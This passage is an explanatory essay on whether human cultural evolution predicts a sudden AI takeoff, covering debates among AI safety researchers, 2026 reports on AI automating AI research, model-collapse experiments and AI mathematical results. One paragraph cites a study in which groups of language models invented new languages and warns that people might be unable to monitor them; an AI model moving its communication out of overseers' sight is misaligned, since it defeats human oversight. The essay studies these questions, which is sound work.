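Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which might make the sixth step look wrong. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest one (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on), so reusing all that work would add little. Even if each model used only twice as much as the last, perfect reuse could at most double the computing power behind the newest one.

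Researchers have also tried methods that resemble evolution, in which a slow outer process adjusts a faster inner learner. In one of these, the inner learner used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer process. Other researchers later got about the same results after removing nearly all of the inner learning. Pope concludes that to repeat the human jump, a developer would have to give an inner learner about a billion times the resources of the outer process and then leave it unsupervised, which would be very inefficient as well as dangerous.

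But Pope considers only the learning that happens in training, and models also take in information when people use them. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and then opening a new chat to see whether the information was still available. It would not be, whereas a person would usually remember it. This is more like the loss of what an animal has learned when it dies than anything that happens between training runs.

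Researchers have since built systems that keep some of what they learn, for example by storing notes or reusable skills. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys this work and finds that AI systems can retain useful changes. So developers may still be able to recover some of the learning that is now wasted. Nobody knows how much, because most of what a model picks up in one conversation would be useless in another.

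### Kulveit's objections

Kulveit's main objection is that animals evolved many ways to pass on information without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers affect their offspring through hormones, and beavers inherit dams. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, and Kulveit thinks these could carry a great deal of information from parent to child. He asks why other species did not take off long ago if passing on more learning is enough for a takeoff.

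Pope replied that these channels are already full. Each generation of animals gets roughly the same head start from its parents, so the benefit does not grow, whereas humans could pass on more and more. Kulveit answered that the channels are not full, and that animals pass on little because the benefits of passing on more do not outweigh the drawbacks.

The experiments with apes and bees partly support both sides. Chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn things from others that they did not discover alone, but most chimpanzees that watched a companion work the vending machine never learned to use it. The experiments cannot show whether apes in the wild would benefit from being better at learning from others.

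Animals could also pass on a lot without a takeoff if a takeoff required retention above some threshold. Suppose new techniques come from combining old ones, so that each generation adds 5 per cent to the stock it inherits. In a population that retains 94 per cent of what it inherits, the stock shrinks by 1 per cent per generation, while in one that retains 96 per cent, it grows by 1 per cent. After 500 generations, or about 12,500 years, the first population has less than 1 per cent of its original stock and the second has about 145 times as much as it started with.

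A slightly better memory or clearer speech could therefore have had an enormous effect without suddenly recovering a billion lost updates. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a nuclear reactor, where the chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 more on average but grows if it leads to 1.001. AI could also have such a threshold, which would make the human case more relevant than Pope allows.

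Kulveit's second objection is that culture may have been a new kind of search as well as a wider channel between parents and children. Ideas spread, change and compete much as genes do, but across many brains at once, and they can outlive any of those brains. On this account, the search led to fire, symbolic language and trade between specialists, each of which brought large benefits. Biological evolution would then have produced a second, faster kind of evolution by accident, and AI systems might do the same.

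He illustrates the difference with a fantasy world in which anyone who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a useful spell. An animal might easily be able to pass on 128 bits but never come across the right ones. In a real example, old telephone lines could always carry much more data than a voice call used, but people could use the extra capacity only once they had modems. If language was like the modem, the jump came from a better code, and counting brain updates would not have predicted it.

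Finally, Kulveit argues that nobody knows which of these accounts is right. Humans today are unusually good at absorbing culture, but this may be a result of the jump rather than its cause, since perhaps 10,000 generations have evolved in a world already shaped by culture. He points out that chihuahuas are much gentler than wolves, but domestication did not start because wolves had a store of unused gentleness. Pope says we can ignore evolution if we understand how the human jump happened and that mechanism does not apply to AI, but Kulveit denies that we understand how the jump happened.

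Pope answered that he had not tried to explain why humans in particular took off. He said he needed to show only that a huge unused resource was necessary for the jump, even if other things were too. Kulveit thought this weaker claim was more likely to be true but much less informative about AI, because almost anything can count as an unused resource, including the energy in firewood.

Kulveit's argument is stronger on this point, because the evidence from tools, genes and population models is consistent with several causes, not only the recovery of lost learning. But his objections do not show that Yudkowsky's inference is sound. Kulveit himself is sceptical of strong conclusions about AI from human evolution, and uncertainty about the cause makes the human case weaker evidence for both sides.

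### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano has a different objection to the ape comparison. Natural selection favoured whatever helped individual chimpanzees have offspring, not inventing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Passing on knowledge barely helps the individual who does it, so a simple change that would have made apes much better at culture could have gone unused for millions of years. Because AI developers always try to make their systems useful, Christiano expects usefulness to improve more smoothly.

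A rough analogy is a runner who takes up cycling and improves quickly at first because their legs and lungs are already strong. Someone who measured only their cycling would see a sudden jump, although their fitness had been improving steadily for years.

Yudkowsky replies that, whatever natural selection was favouring, a modified ape turned out to be able to do nuclear physics, so minds with that sort of generality are possible. This is true, but it doesn't show how suddenly such a mind would appear in AI. Developers looking for general ability may find it early, in a system that is still weak in other ways. Yudkowsky accepts this is plausible, but doubts such a system would stay weak for long once its developers gave it 100 times as much computing power.

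Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He asked whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and gave this a 50 per cent chance. He considered three reasons why other species have so little culture, and estimated how likely each was to be the most important:

- Advanced cultural skills are not very useful to a species with less general intelligence and weaker social skills than humans have (40 per cent).
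- They would be useful, but natural selection does not directly favour them (45 per cent).
- They are too complex for such a species to evolve (15 per cent).

Only the second reason clearly supports Christiano. The first would mean that culture becomes valuable quite suddenly as other abilities improve. For example, raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the average number of people it passes through before someone gets it wrong. AI abilities might combine in a similar way.

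One reader objected that there must have been simple changes, because humans evolved. Ngo replied that by simple changes he meant ones that moderate selection for culture could produce in, say, 100,000 years. The vending machine experiment slightly supports the possibility of such changes, because some chimpanzees learned from others far more readily than the rest. If the difference was partly genetic, a breeder could select for it, but nobody knows whether it was or how far such breeding could go.

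Even a clear "yes" would not settle the argument. Christiano could say that evolution missed an easy improvement because it was not selecting for culture, and that AI developers would not do the same. Yudkowsky could say that an easy improvement with enormous effects is what he has been warning about. They would then disagree about whether AI developers are likely to overlook such improvements for long.

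Ngo thinks people might neglect some simple but powerful changes to their AI systems, and gave only a 30 per cent chance that they will continually pursue all of them. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. Delay can make a jump larger, because some ideas work better with more computing power. If researchers discover such an idea ten years late, when computing is much cheaper, it may bring a large gain all at once. But people can do the parts of a job that an AI system can't, so a system that lacks one important ability can still be useful. This would make economic progress smoother than progress in the underlying technology.

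### Changes that can happen only once

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that no later mind can repeat two steps that separate humans from chimpanzees: acquiring symbolic language and cumulative technology for the first time. Future minds can improve on human physics, for example, but people have already gone from no physics to some. Vinding also stresses that most of the gap opened through culture, between early humans and humans today, rather than soon after the split from chimpanzees.

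So AI need not be to us what we are to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee cannot understand anything about elections, but people can already describe some of the limits on any future machine, such as the speed of light. Vinding does not conclude that AI is safe, but he thinks the comparison with chimpanzees leads people to expect a single AI system to quickly get far ahead of everyone else, and to give too little attention to institutions and culture.

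The weakness of this argument is that a change that can happen only once can still be followed by other large changes. The first animals with nervous systems went from no learning within a lifetime to some. That could also happen only once, but language still came later. AI systems might gain abilities that humans have never had, such as copying a skilled mind in full or redesigning their own workings. We can't tell from the history of apes whether any of these would matter as much as language.

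Vinding also uses chess to challenge the idea that all humans fall within a narrow band of ability. On the usual rating scale, a beginner scores about 300, the highest human rating ever is 2,882, and the best possible player might reach about 3,600. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997. This shows that machines can take a long time to cross the human range. But perfect play sets a ceiling on chess ability, and there is no sign of a ceiling close to human ability in science or engineering.

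Another version of the argument, from the forum LessWrong, starts from the finding that toddlers greatly outdo chimpanzees at learning from others but not at physical problems. Early apes were in a trap, because skill at learning from others brought little benefit while there was little culture to learn. Language models avoided it because they had a vast supply of human text from the beginning. The writer therefore treats chimpanzees as only weak evidence for a fast takeoff.

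The tests behind this argument were too coarse to show that toddlers and chimpanzees reason equally well about physical things. The writer also accepts that a model's ability to use what it reads could improve suddenly. And the argument depends on the stock of knowledge available to models staying nearly constant, which holds only until AI systems start adding significantly to it.

### AI that does AI research

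Pope accepts that a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems took over the research that improves AI, or gathered new data to teach themselves new skills. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly introduce a learner many thousands of times faster than any before it. He also thinks researchers can test the risks on existing systems, and that most methods for keeping AI aligned with human aims would still work.

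Evolution offers no good precedent for AI systems doing AI research, because humans have never been able to redesign their own brains. But this difference could make progress faster as well as slower. Yudkowsky imagines a system that could be made 100 times larger by adding chips and could run some of its thoughts 10,000 times faster, which was impossible for early human brains.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that as of May the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its main codebase. In a standard test of making a small AI training program run faster, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

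The same report describes Claude agents working on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. Two researchers had spent a week on it and closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. But the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

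Anthropic considers choosing goals the largest remaining weakness. It looked at 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, and found that its best model suggested a better next step 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models suggested a better step only about 20 per cent of the time. The models can therefore help researchers recover from mistakes, but cannot yet replace their judgement.

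OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account. In September the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For every day its research staff worked in August, its agents did 3.1 days of work. But people still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

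Agents have done much worse at discovering new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could match a training technique that human researchers had recently invented and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The result is limited to one technique, but the test measured the ability to discover methods, which counting lines of code does not.

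AI's effect on the overall pace is harder to measure. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic had made as much progress in the past year as it would previously have made in two. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. That would mean AI made progress about two thirds faster (2 years' worth instead of 1.2). Anthropic commissioned the report and withheld the most useful evidence from publication, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

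An increase of two thirds is large for a research field, but tiny compared with the 100,000-fold difference in Pope's account of culture. The increase could grow, but the work people still have to do themselves will limit it. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most ten times faster. Anthropic has already found that its staff struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. The *Technical primer*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in November 2026, also reports that people still decide which ideas to pursue.

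A takeoff depends mostly on whether each improvement makes the next one quicker. Suppose AI ability doubles in one year. If each later doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If each takes 10 per cent longer than the one before, because the remaining problems get harder faster than AI gets better at solving them, ten doublings take about 16 years. Wen found that some systems have improved their own methods of self-improvement, but only in limited settings, and that no study has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

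## How much of the source of the jump pretraining captures

If humans owe their power to culture, how much of the source of that power a language model gets from pretraining depends on what "culture" means. The word can mean three different things, and pretraining supplies much more of one than of the others, even though the model processes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

### The record, the learner and the process

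Culture can mean the record of techniques, facts and concepts that people have accumulated. It can mean the ability to learn from that record, which chimpanzees raised in human homes largely lacked. It can also mean the process by which a population adds to the record, as people try things, copy what works and teach one another. The Polar Inuit lost part of their record in an epidemic but kept the ability to learn, so they took up kayaks again as soon as visitors showed them how.

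Pretraining gives a model a large part of the written record. It leaves out whatever nobody wrote down and much that words convey poorly, such as how hard to strike a flint.

The ability to learn is harder to assess, because language models learn in two ways. First, training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) estimates that a child becomes fluent after tens of millions of words, while developers train a modern model on tens of trillions, about a million times as many. Second, a trained model can learn from the text a user gives it, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it develops during pretraining without anyone programming it in.

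Pretraining supplies very little of the process. The training text is a snapshot, and the weights stop changing when training ends. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, developers who want to update a model can either retrain it on everything it had already learned plus the new material, or train it on the new material alone, which tends to make it lose some of what it knew.

Each explanation of the human jump therefore leads to a different forecast for AI.

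| If the jump came mainly from | Pretraining has supplied | Further gains would come from |
|---|---|---|
| a late change in the brain | what people later did with that brain, but perhaps no equivalent of the change | a better design for the learner, possibly all at once |
| a long and uneven build-up | many of the pieces | many separate improvements, arriving at different times |
| transmitted culture | most of what matters, apart from unwritten skills | new knowledge, as fast as people or machines produce it |
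| individual reasoning | examples of reasoning, and some skill at it | better reasoning, which could get much more out of the same text |
| numbers and contact | the discoveries of past populations | many systems that try different things and share the results |

These forecasts can come true together, because the causes multiply each other's effects. A tenfold improvement in the learner raises capability from 1 to 10 if the record is 1, but from 100 to 1,000 if the record is 100. Early *Homo sapiens* had little to learn from, so a better brain could have raised capability only slowly. An AI system with a better way of learning would have the whole written record from the first day. A sudden gain in AI therefore remains possible even if culture caused most of the human jump and, as Pope argues, developers have little wasted learning to recover.

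### What a vocabulary carries

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) argue in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that text carries much of what matters, and that human intelligence depends less on the power of individual minds than on language and the rest of culture.

Their clearest example is number words. Very few people could invent a set of words for exact quantities, but children who hear such words learn them easily. People without number words struggle with exact quantities, even when they live in a society that counts. A vocabulary therefore looks like cumulative culture in Boyd and Richerson's strict sense, and every language contains thousands of these ready-made concepts.

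To predict text well, a model has to learn more than which words tend to occur together. If a story mentions that someone left the milk out on a hot day, a model that represents what heat does to milk can better predict the next sentence. Lupyan and colleagues argue that enough training of this kind produces a compressed model of the world as people describe it, including causal links, which many researchers had thought nobody could learn by passive observation, let alone by passively observing language.

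Text can do this because other people have already run the experiments. A reader can learn that crushed manioc releases cyanide without poisoning anyone. But the record also contains false explanations, like the Fijian warning about babies with shark skin, and a model that learns only from text has to sort true explanations from false ones by comparing texts.

Lupyan and colleagues also cite evidence that language changes how people think. Children who are born deaf and are not exposed to a conventional sign language have trouble with some tasks about space and other people's thoughts. Adults who lose language after a stroke do worse on some nonverbal reasoning puzzles and find it harder to notice that cherries and bricks have the same colour. In experiments, people learn categories more easily when the categories have names. The experiments are the best evidence, because a deaf child without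 sign language misses years of conversation as well as words, and a stroke can damage both language and reasoning.

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and others disagree. They found that the brain regions that respond to sentences do not respond when people work with numbers or think about what someone else believes, and concluded that language is for communicating thoughts rather than having them. Lupyan and colleagues reply that language may help to build an ability that later works without it. This is possible, since an adult who learned number words as a child may no longer need them to do a sum. The dispute matters less for the question about AI than it seems to, because even if people use language only to communicate, they use it to communicate what they have found out, and a model can learn that from text.

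A more direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, such as video. Lupyan and colleagues predict that networks without language could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle with analogies and with skills unrelated to survival.

### What minds do without language

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum agrees that language is what makes humans so powerful, but thinks AI developers have started in the wrong place. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026), he argues that intelligence begins with the ability to model the world, predict what different actions would do, and choose among them. Mice can do this without any text and with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. Children do it before they can talk, which is partly why they learn to talk so quickly. He calls this route "growing up", and contrasts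 it with "scaling up", in which developers start with a simple way of learning patterns and hope that more data will produce everything else.

Tenenbaum thinks this explains why the abilities of language models are so uneven. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, one of the hardest contests for American high-school students, but less than 75 per cent on a contest for third and fourth graders. In a study published in January 2025, models that could process images could name the colours of the blocks in a stack but were poor at judging whether the stack would fall.

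His group has built systems that divide the work differently. In one experiment, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model only translated each description into code. A separate program then simulated the bump several times and counted the fallen blocks. The system's answers matched people's judgements almost as well as the answers of an earlier version that worked from pictures.

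That is good evidence that people imagine such scenes by something like simulation, but weaker evidence about the limits of language models. The experiment measured agreement with people's judgments about blocks, which can be wrong, and researchers had written part of the simulation themselves. A model that can write and run code can also build a simulation when it needs one, so the whole system may not share the bare model's weakness.

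The example of mice also makes it hard to use this argument to explain the human jump. If mice and chimpanzees can model the physical world, that ability existed long before the jump. It may be necessary for everything that came later, but it does not distinguish humans from other animals. Language models would then have a great deal of what humans added, but perhaps too little of the older ability that humans built on. Fixing this could make them much more capable, but it would not repeat the step from ape to human.

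Tenenbaum himself gives the written record a large role in that step. He says that once children can read, their knowledge and their ability to learn help each other grow faster.

### Whether people need a record at all

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a stronger claim in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). He points out that people invented farming, science, computers and rockets with a single, unmodified brain design and no earlier record of how to do these things. He argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, so they improve quickly up to the level of existing human knowledge and then plateau.

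Byrnes concludes that the brain uses a fairly simple and much better way of learning, which AI researchers have not yet found. Once a system based on it does anything impressive, he expects it to need perhaps 30 person-years of further research or less, over two years at most, to go far beyond human ability.

One of Byrnes's examples is Nicaraguan Sign Language. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared language created it, with its own grammar, after schools began bringing them together in the late 1970s. Byrnes says a language model trained on data with no grammatical language would never start producing any.

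One reader replied that brains do not do these things on their own. Bright children can manage without much schooling, but they still learn to speak by imitating adults and grow up among other people's books and tools. The reader had never heard of a brilliant person who grew up without human contact, and thought that language had probably taken centuries or millennia to develop. Byrnes then softened his wording to say that the right learning method *could* do all this in a suitable environment. He suggested a minimal environment of some practice at tasks like stacking blocks and free access to the internet, which would give the system the cultural record too.

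The sign language only partly supports each side. The children had no grammatical language to imitate, which supports Byrnes, but they created theirs as a group. Deaf people who grow up without other signers usually develop gestures to use with their families, not a full language. Some of the evidence that people need number words comes from them. A community of human learners seems to have been enough, which suggests that the language came from the process of cultural learning rather than from the cultural record or the individual brain alone.

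A single brain design also cannot explain why farming came nearly 300,000 years after *Homo sapiens* appeared. If the brain changed during that time, Byrnes's example is much weaker.

### Learning a subject from its textbook

Byrnes proposes a way to separate the record from the ability to learn. In the discussion of a later essay, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines training a model on text with linear algebra and everything derived from it removed. The model then reads several linear algebra textbooks with its weights fixed. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

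His reason is that a model produces text one piece at a time, and for each piece it passes everything written so far through a fixed number of layers. The concepts in linear algebra build on one another; eigenvectors, for example, make no sense to someone who does not understand matrices. Byrnes thinks there are too many levels of concepts for the model to work through in one pass, and it has to start over for the next piece of text. A human student spends weeks on the same book, and her brain changes as she reads, so a sentence that meant nothing in the first week is clear in the fourth.

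Another participant replied that the model can write notes. If it works out what a matrix is and writes a good explanation, it can use that explanation in later passes and go on to the next concept. Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook, which the model would not understand either. The other participant accepted that current models are bad at writing explanations they can use themselves, but thought that further training could teach them to do it. He added that AI systems may not need to learn many new concepts to automate AI research, because they have already learned many from human text.

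Nobody has run the experiment. It would be expensive because developers would have to remove a subject from trillions of words, which is difficult, and train a large model from scratch. If the model succeeded, pretraining would have supplied a general ability to learn as well as a record. If it failed, much of what looks like quick learning in today's models would be recognition of concepts already in their training data. Later models might soon succeed even if this one failed, because researchers are working on ways to quickly update a model's weights from a document.

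### A model that had never seen human text

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich ran roughly the opposite experiment, training a model to learn in context without any human record.

Small random programs generated the training data. Each program has between 8 and 32 variables that repeatedly change one another's values according to randomly chosen rules, and it outputs one byte, a number from 0 to 255, at every step. Every training sequence came from a new program, so to do well the model had to infer each sequence's rules from the part it had already seen, rather than memorise sequences. The model has about 300 million weights, which is small by current standards, and trained on 150 billion bytes.

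The researchers then fixed the weights and gave the model Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. They measured its predictions in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(bᵢ)

Here n is the number of bytes and p(bᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the byte that came next. A model with no information about the text gives all 256 values equal probability and scores 8. After a million bytes of a language, or about 200,000 words of English, the model scored between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among roughly two to five equally likely bytes. The scores can't be used to rank the languages, partly because a Chinese or Hindi character takes up three bytes and an English letter only one.

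Given lists of numerals, the same model learned to count and to pick the larger of two three-digit numbers. Like people, it did better when the numbers were further apart. It was right 97 per cent of the time when one number was half the other, and 68 per cent when they differed by a fifteenth.

So some ability to learn a language does not depend on human text. But predicting bytes requires much less than understanding a language does. PPMd, an ordinary file-compression method that counts which bytes tend to follow which, needed 1.82 bits per byte for computer code, compared with 1.54 for the model. The model also predicted Wikipedia text less well than ordinary language models did. Human text influenced the model indirectly too, because the researchers chose the settings of their random programs based on how well the trained model did on real language.

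The experiment still shows that with AI, unlike with people, researchers can vary the record and the learner independently. For example, they could give this model increasing amounts of human text and measure how much each addition improves its ability to learn something unrelated.

### Copies of copies

To continue the process by themselves, AI systems have to learn from what other AI systems produce. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) treats this as cultural transmission and uses Henrich's and Rogers's models to study what gets lost.

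Le began with very simple models that predict each word from the two before it, and trained them on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each later generation trained on text from the previous generation, mixed with some fresh text from the book. After 12 generations, Le counted how many of the rarer words survived. Le also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. Higher perplexity means worse predictions.

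| Fresh human text | Rare words kept, Darwin | Rare words kept, Melville | Rise in perplexity, Darwin | Rise in perplexity, Melville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 18% | 7.7 times | 4.1 times |
| 10% | 49% | 47% | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 30% | 75% | 73% | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 86% | 87% | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |

A little fresh text helps a lot because it does not have to replace everything in each generation. Let φ be the share of rare words that the fresh text contains by itself, and σ the share of the rest that copying passes on. The share that the models hold then settles at

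q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ)

For Darwin, φ is 0.15, 0.40 and 0.60 in the three mixtures. If copying passes on 80 per cent, the formula gives 47, 77 and 88 per cent, close to what Le measured. Without fresh text, φ is zero and q eventually falls to zero.

Le found the same pattern in OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model. After ten generations without fresh text, its perplexity on human writing had risen from 47 to 102, and 59 per cent of the rare words remained. With 10 per cent fresh text, perplexity levelled off at 68, and 69 per cent of the rare words remained. With 30 per cent, the figures were 56 and 81 per cent, and with 50 per cent, they were 52 and 89 per cent. Without fresh text, this model lost fewer words than the simple ones, probably because each generation started from the original pretrained weights, which had been trained on human writing.

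These losses occur when copies replace the original text. When Le kept all the earlier text and added to it, the simple models lost no rare words, though their predictions still got somewhat worse. Developers can keep the human text they already have, so later models can still be trained on Darwin. But developers will also need new information, because the world changes.

Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each a city, and trained versions of OPT-125m on sentences about where they lived. When nobody moved, models that inherited their predecessors' weights and trained on text that was 30 per cent fresh gave the right city for 65 per cent of the people. Models that started afresh in each generation with only fresh text got 55 per cent right, so the inherited weights worked a little like a ratchet. But when 40 per cent of the people moved in each generation, the inheriting models got only 28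 per cent right and gave a previous city for another 21 per cent.

People also have to keep writing fresh text for models to learn from. Le applies Rogers's argument about copying to people who can ask a model instead of finding things out. Suppose that finding something out is worth 1 and takes 0.3 in effort, while asking takes none. More and more people then ask, which leaves less fresh text for the next model. This continues until the model is right only 70 per cent of the time and people are no better off than before they had it. If they can check an answer with 0.05 in effort and look further when it is wrong, the average benefit minus effort settles at about 0.93 instead of 0.7. These results come from equations and simulations, not from real users, and they assume that learning takes everyone the same effort. When the effort differs between people, some gain from the model even without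 checking.

### Choosing what to copy

People are selective about what they copy, and model developers can be too. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two larger models on model-written text for ten generations and measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Their score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Copying at first made the language more regular, but with nobody needing to understand it, the language then lost structure.

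Keeping a random 70 per cent of the text in each generation did not prevent the fall. Keeping the 70 per cent that scored best on tests of usefulness, such as whether another model could answer questions from it, did prevent it. This fits the view that culture improves through selective copying, although the choice of test matters a great deal. Selecting typical text works against novelty, as copying the majority does. When Le kept the text to which a model assigned the highest probability, OPT-125m retained only 5 per cent of its rare words, compared with 57 per cent when Le kept a random half.

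AI systems can also create something new and pass it on. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of language models developed new languages to communicate with one another. Newcomers could learn some of these languages, even when they were weaker models that could not have developed one themselves. *GlossoGen* concludes that current models have the ingredients for cumulative cultural evolution, and warns that people might be unable to monitor what models say in such languages.

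The weaker models resemble the chimpanzees that learned to use a vending machine none of them had mastered alone. They are less like the deaf children in Nicaragua who created a sign language, because every model had already learned human languages in pretraining. Having the abilities that cumulative culture requires also doesn't mean the models have accumulated anything. A stronger test would run for many generations to see whether later groups produce something that no single model, however strong, could produce from the start.

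### Mathematics

Systems built on pretraining have already added to mathematical knowledge. In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of a problem that might stay unsolved however much money people spent on it. The hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026. The month before, OpenAI had posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had been given. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for a classic problem about networks, and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

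These results show that systems that begin with human text can go beyond existing human knowledge. They do not refute Byrnes's narrower claim about imitation, because the systems do more than imitate. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The resulting system can work on one problem for a long time, trying and discarding many approaches. The system that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computers, found the proof on the third day of a run.

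The model may have succeeded because it had learned from the work of thousands of mathematicians and could combine results that no one person knew, which would support the cultural explanation. But earlier models had access to the same papers and did not solve these problems, so a supporter of individual reasoning can argue that better reasoning made the difference. A proof produced this way is consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, developers would have to vary one component at a time, for example by giving the same computing time to a model without reinforcement learning, or the same reinforcement learning to a model trained on much less mathematics.

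Mathematics also suits this kind of work unusually well because a computer can check a proof. The check adds information that was not in the model's output, as fresh human text did in Le's experiments, so a system can learn from its successes without gradually accumulating its own mistakes. In a field like medicine, finding out whether a new idea works may take years of trials. AI systems may therefore be able to continue the process by themselves in mathematics and programming well before they can in fields where ideas must be tested by experiment or observation.
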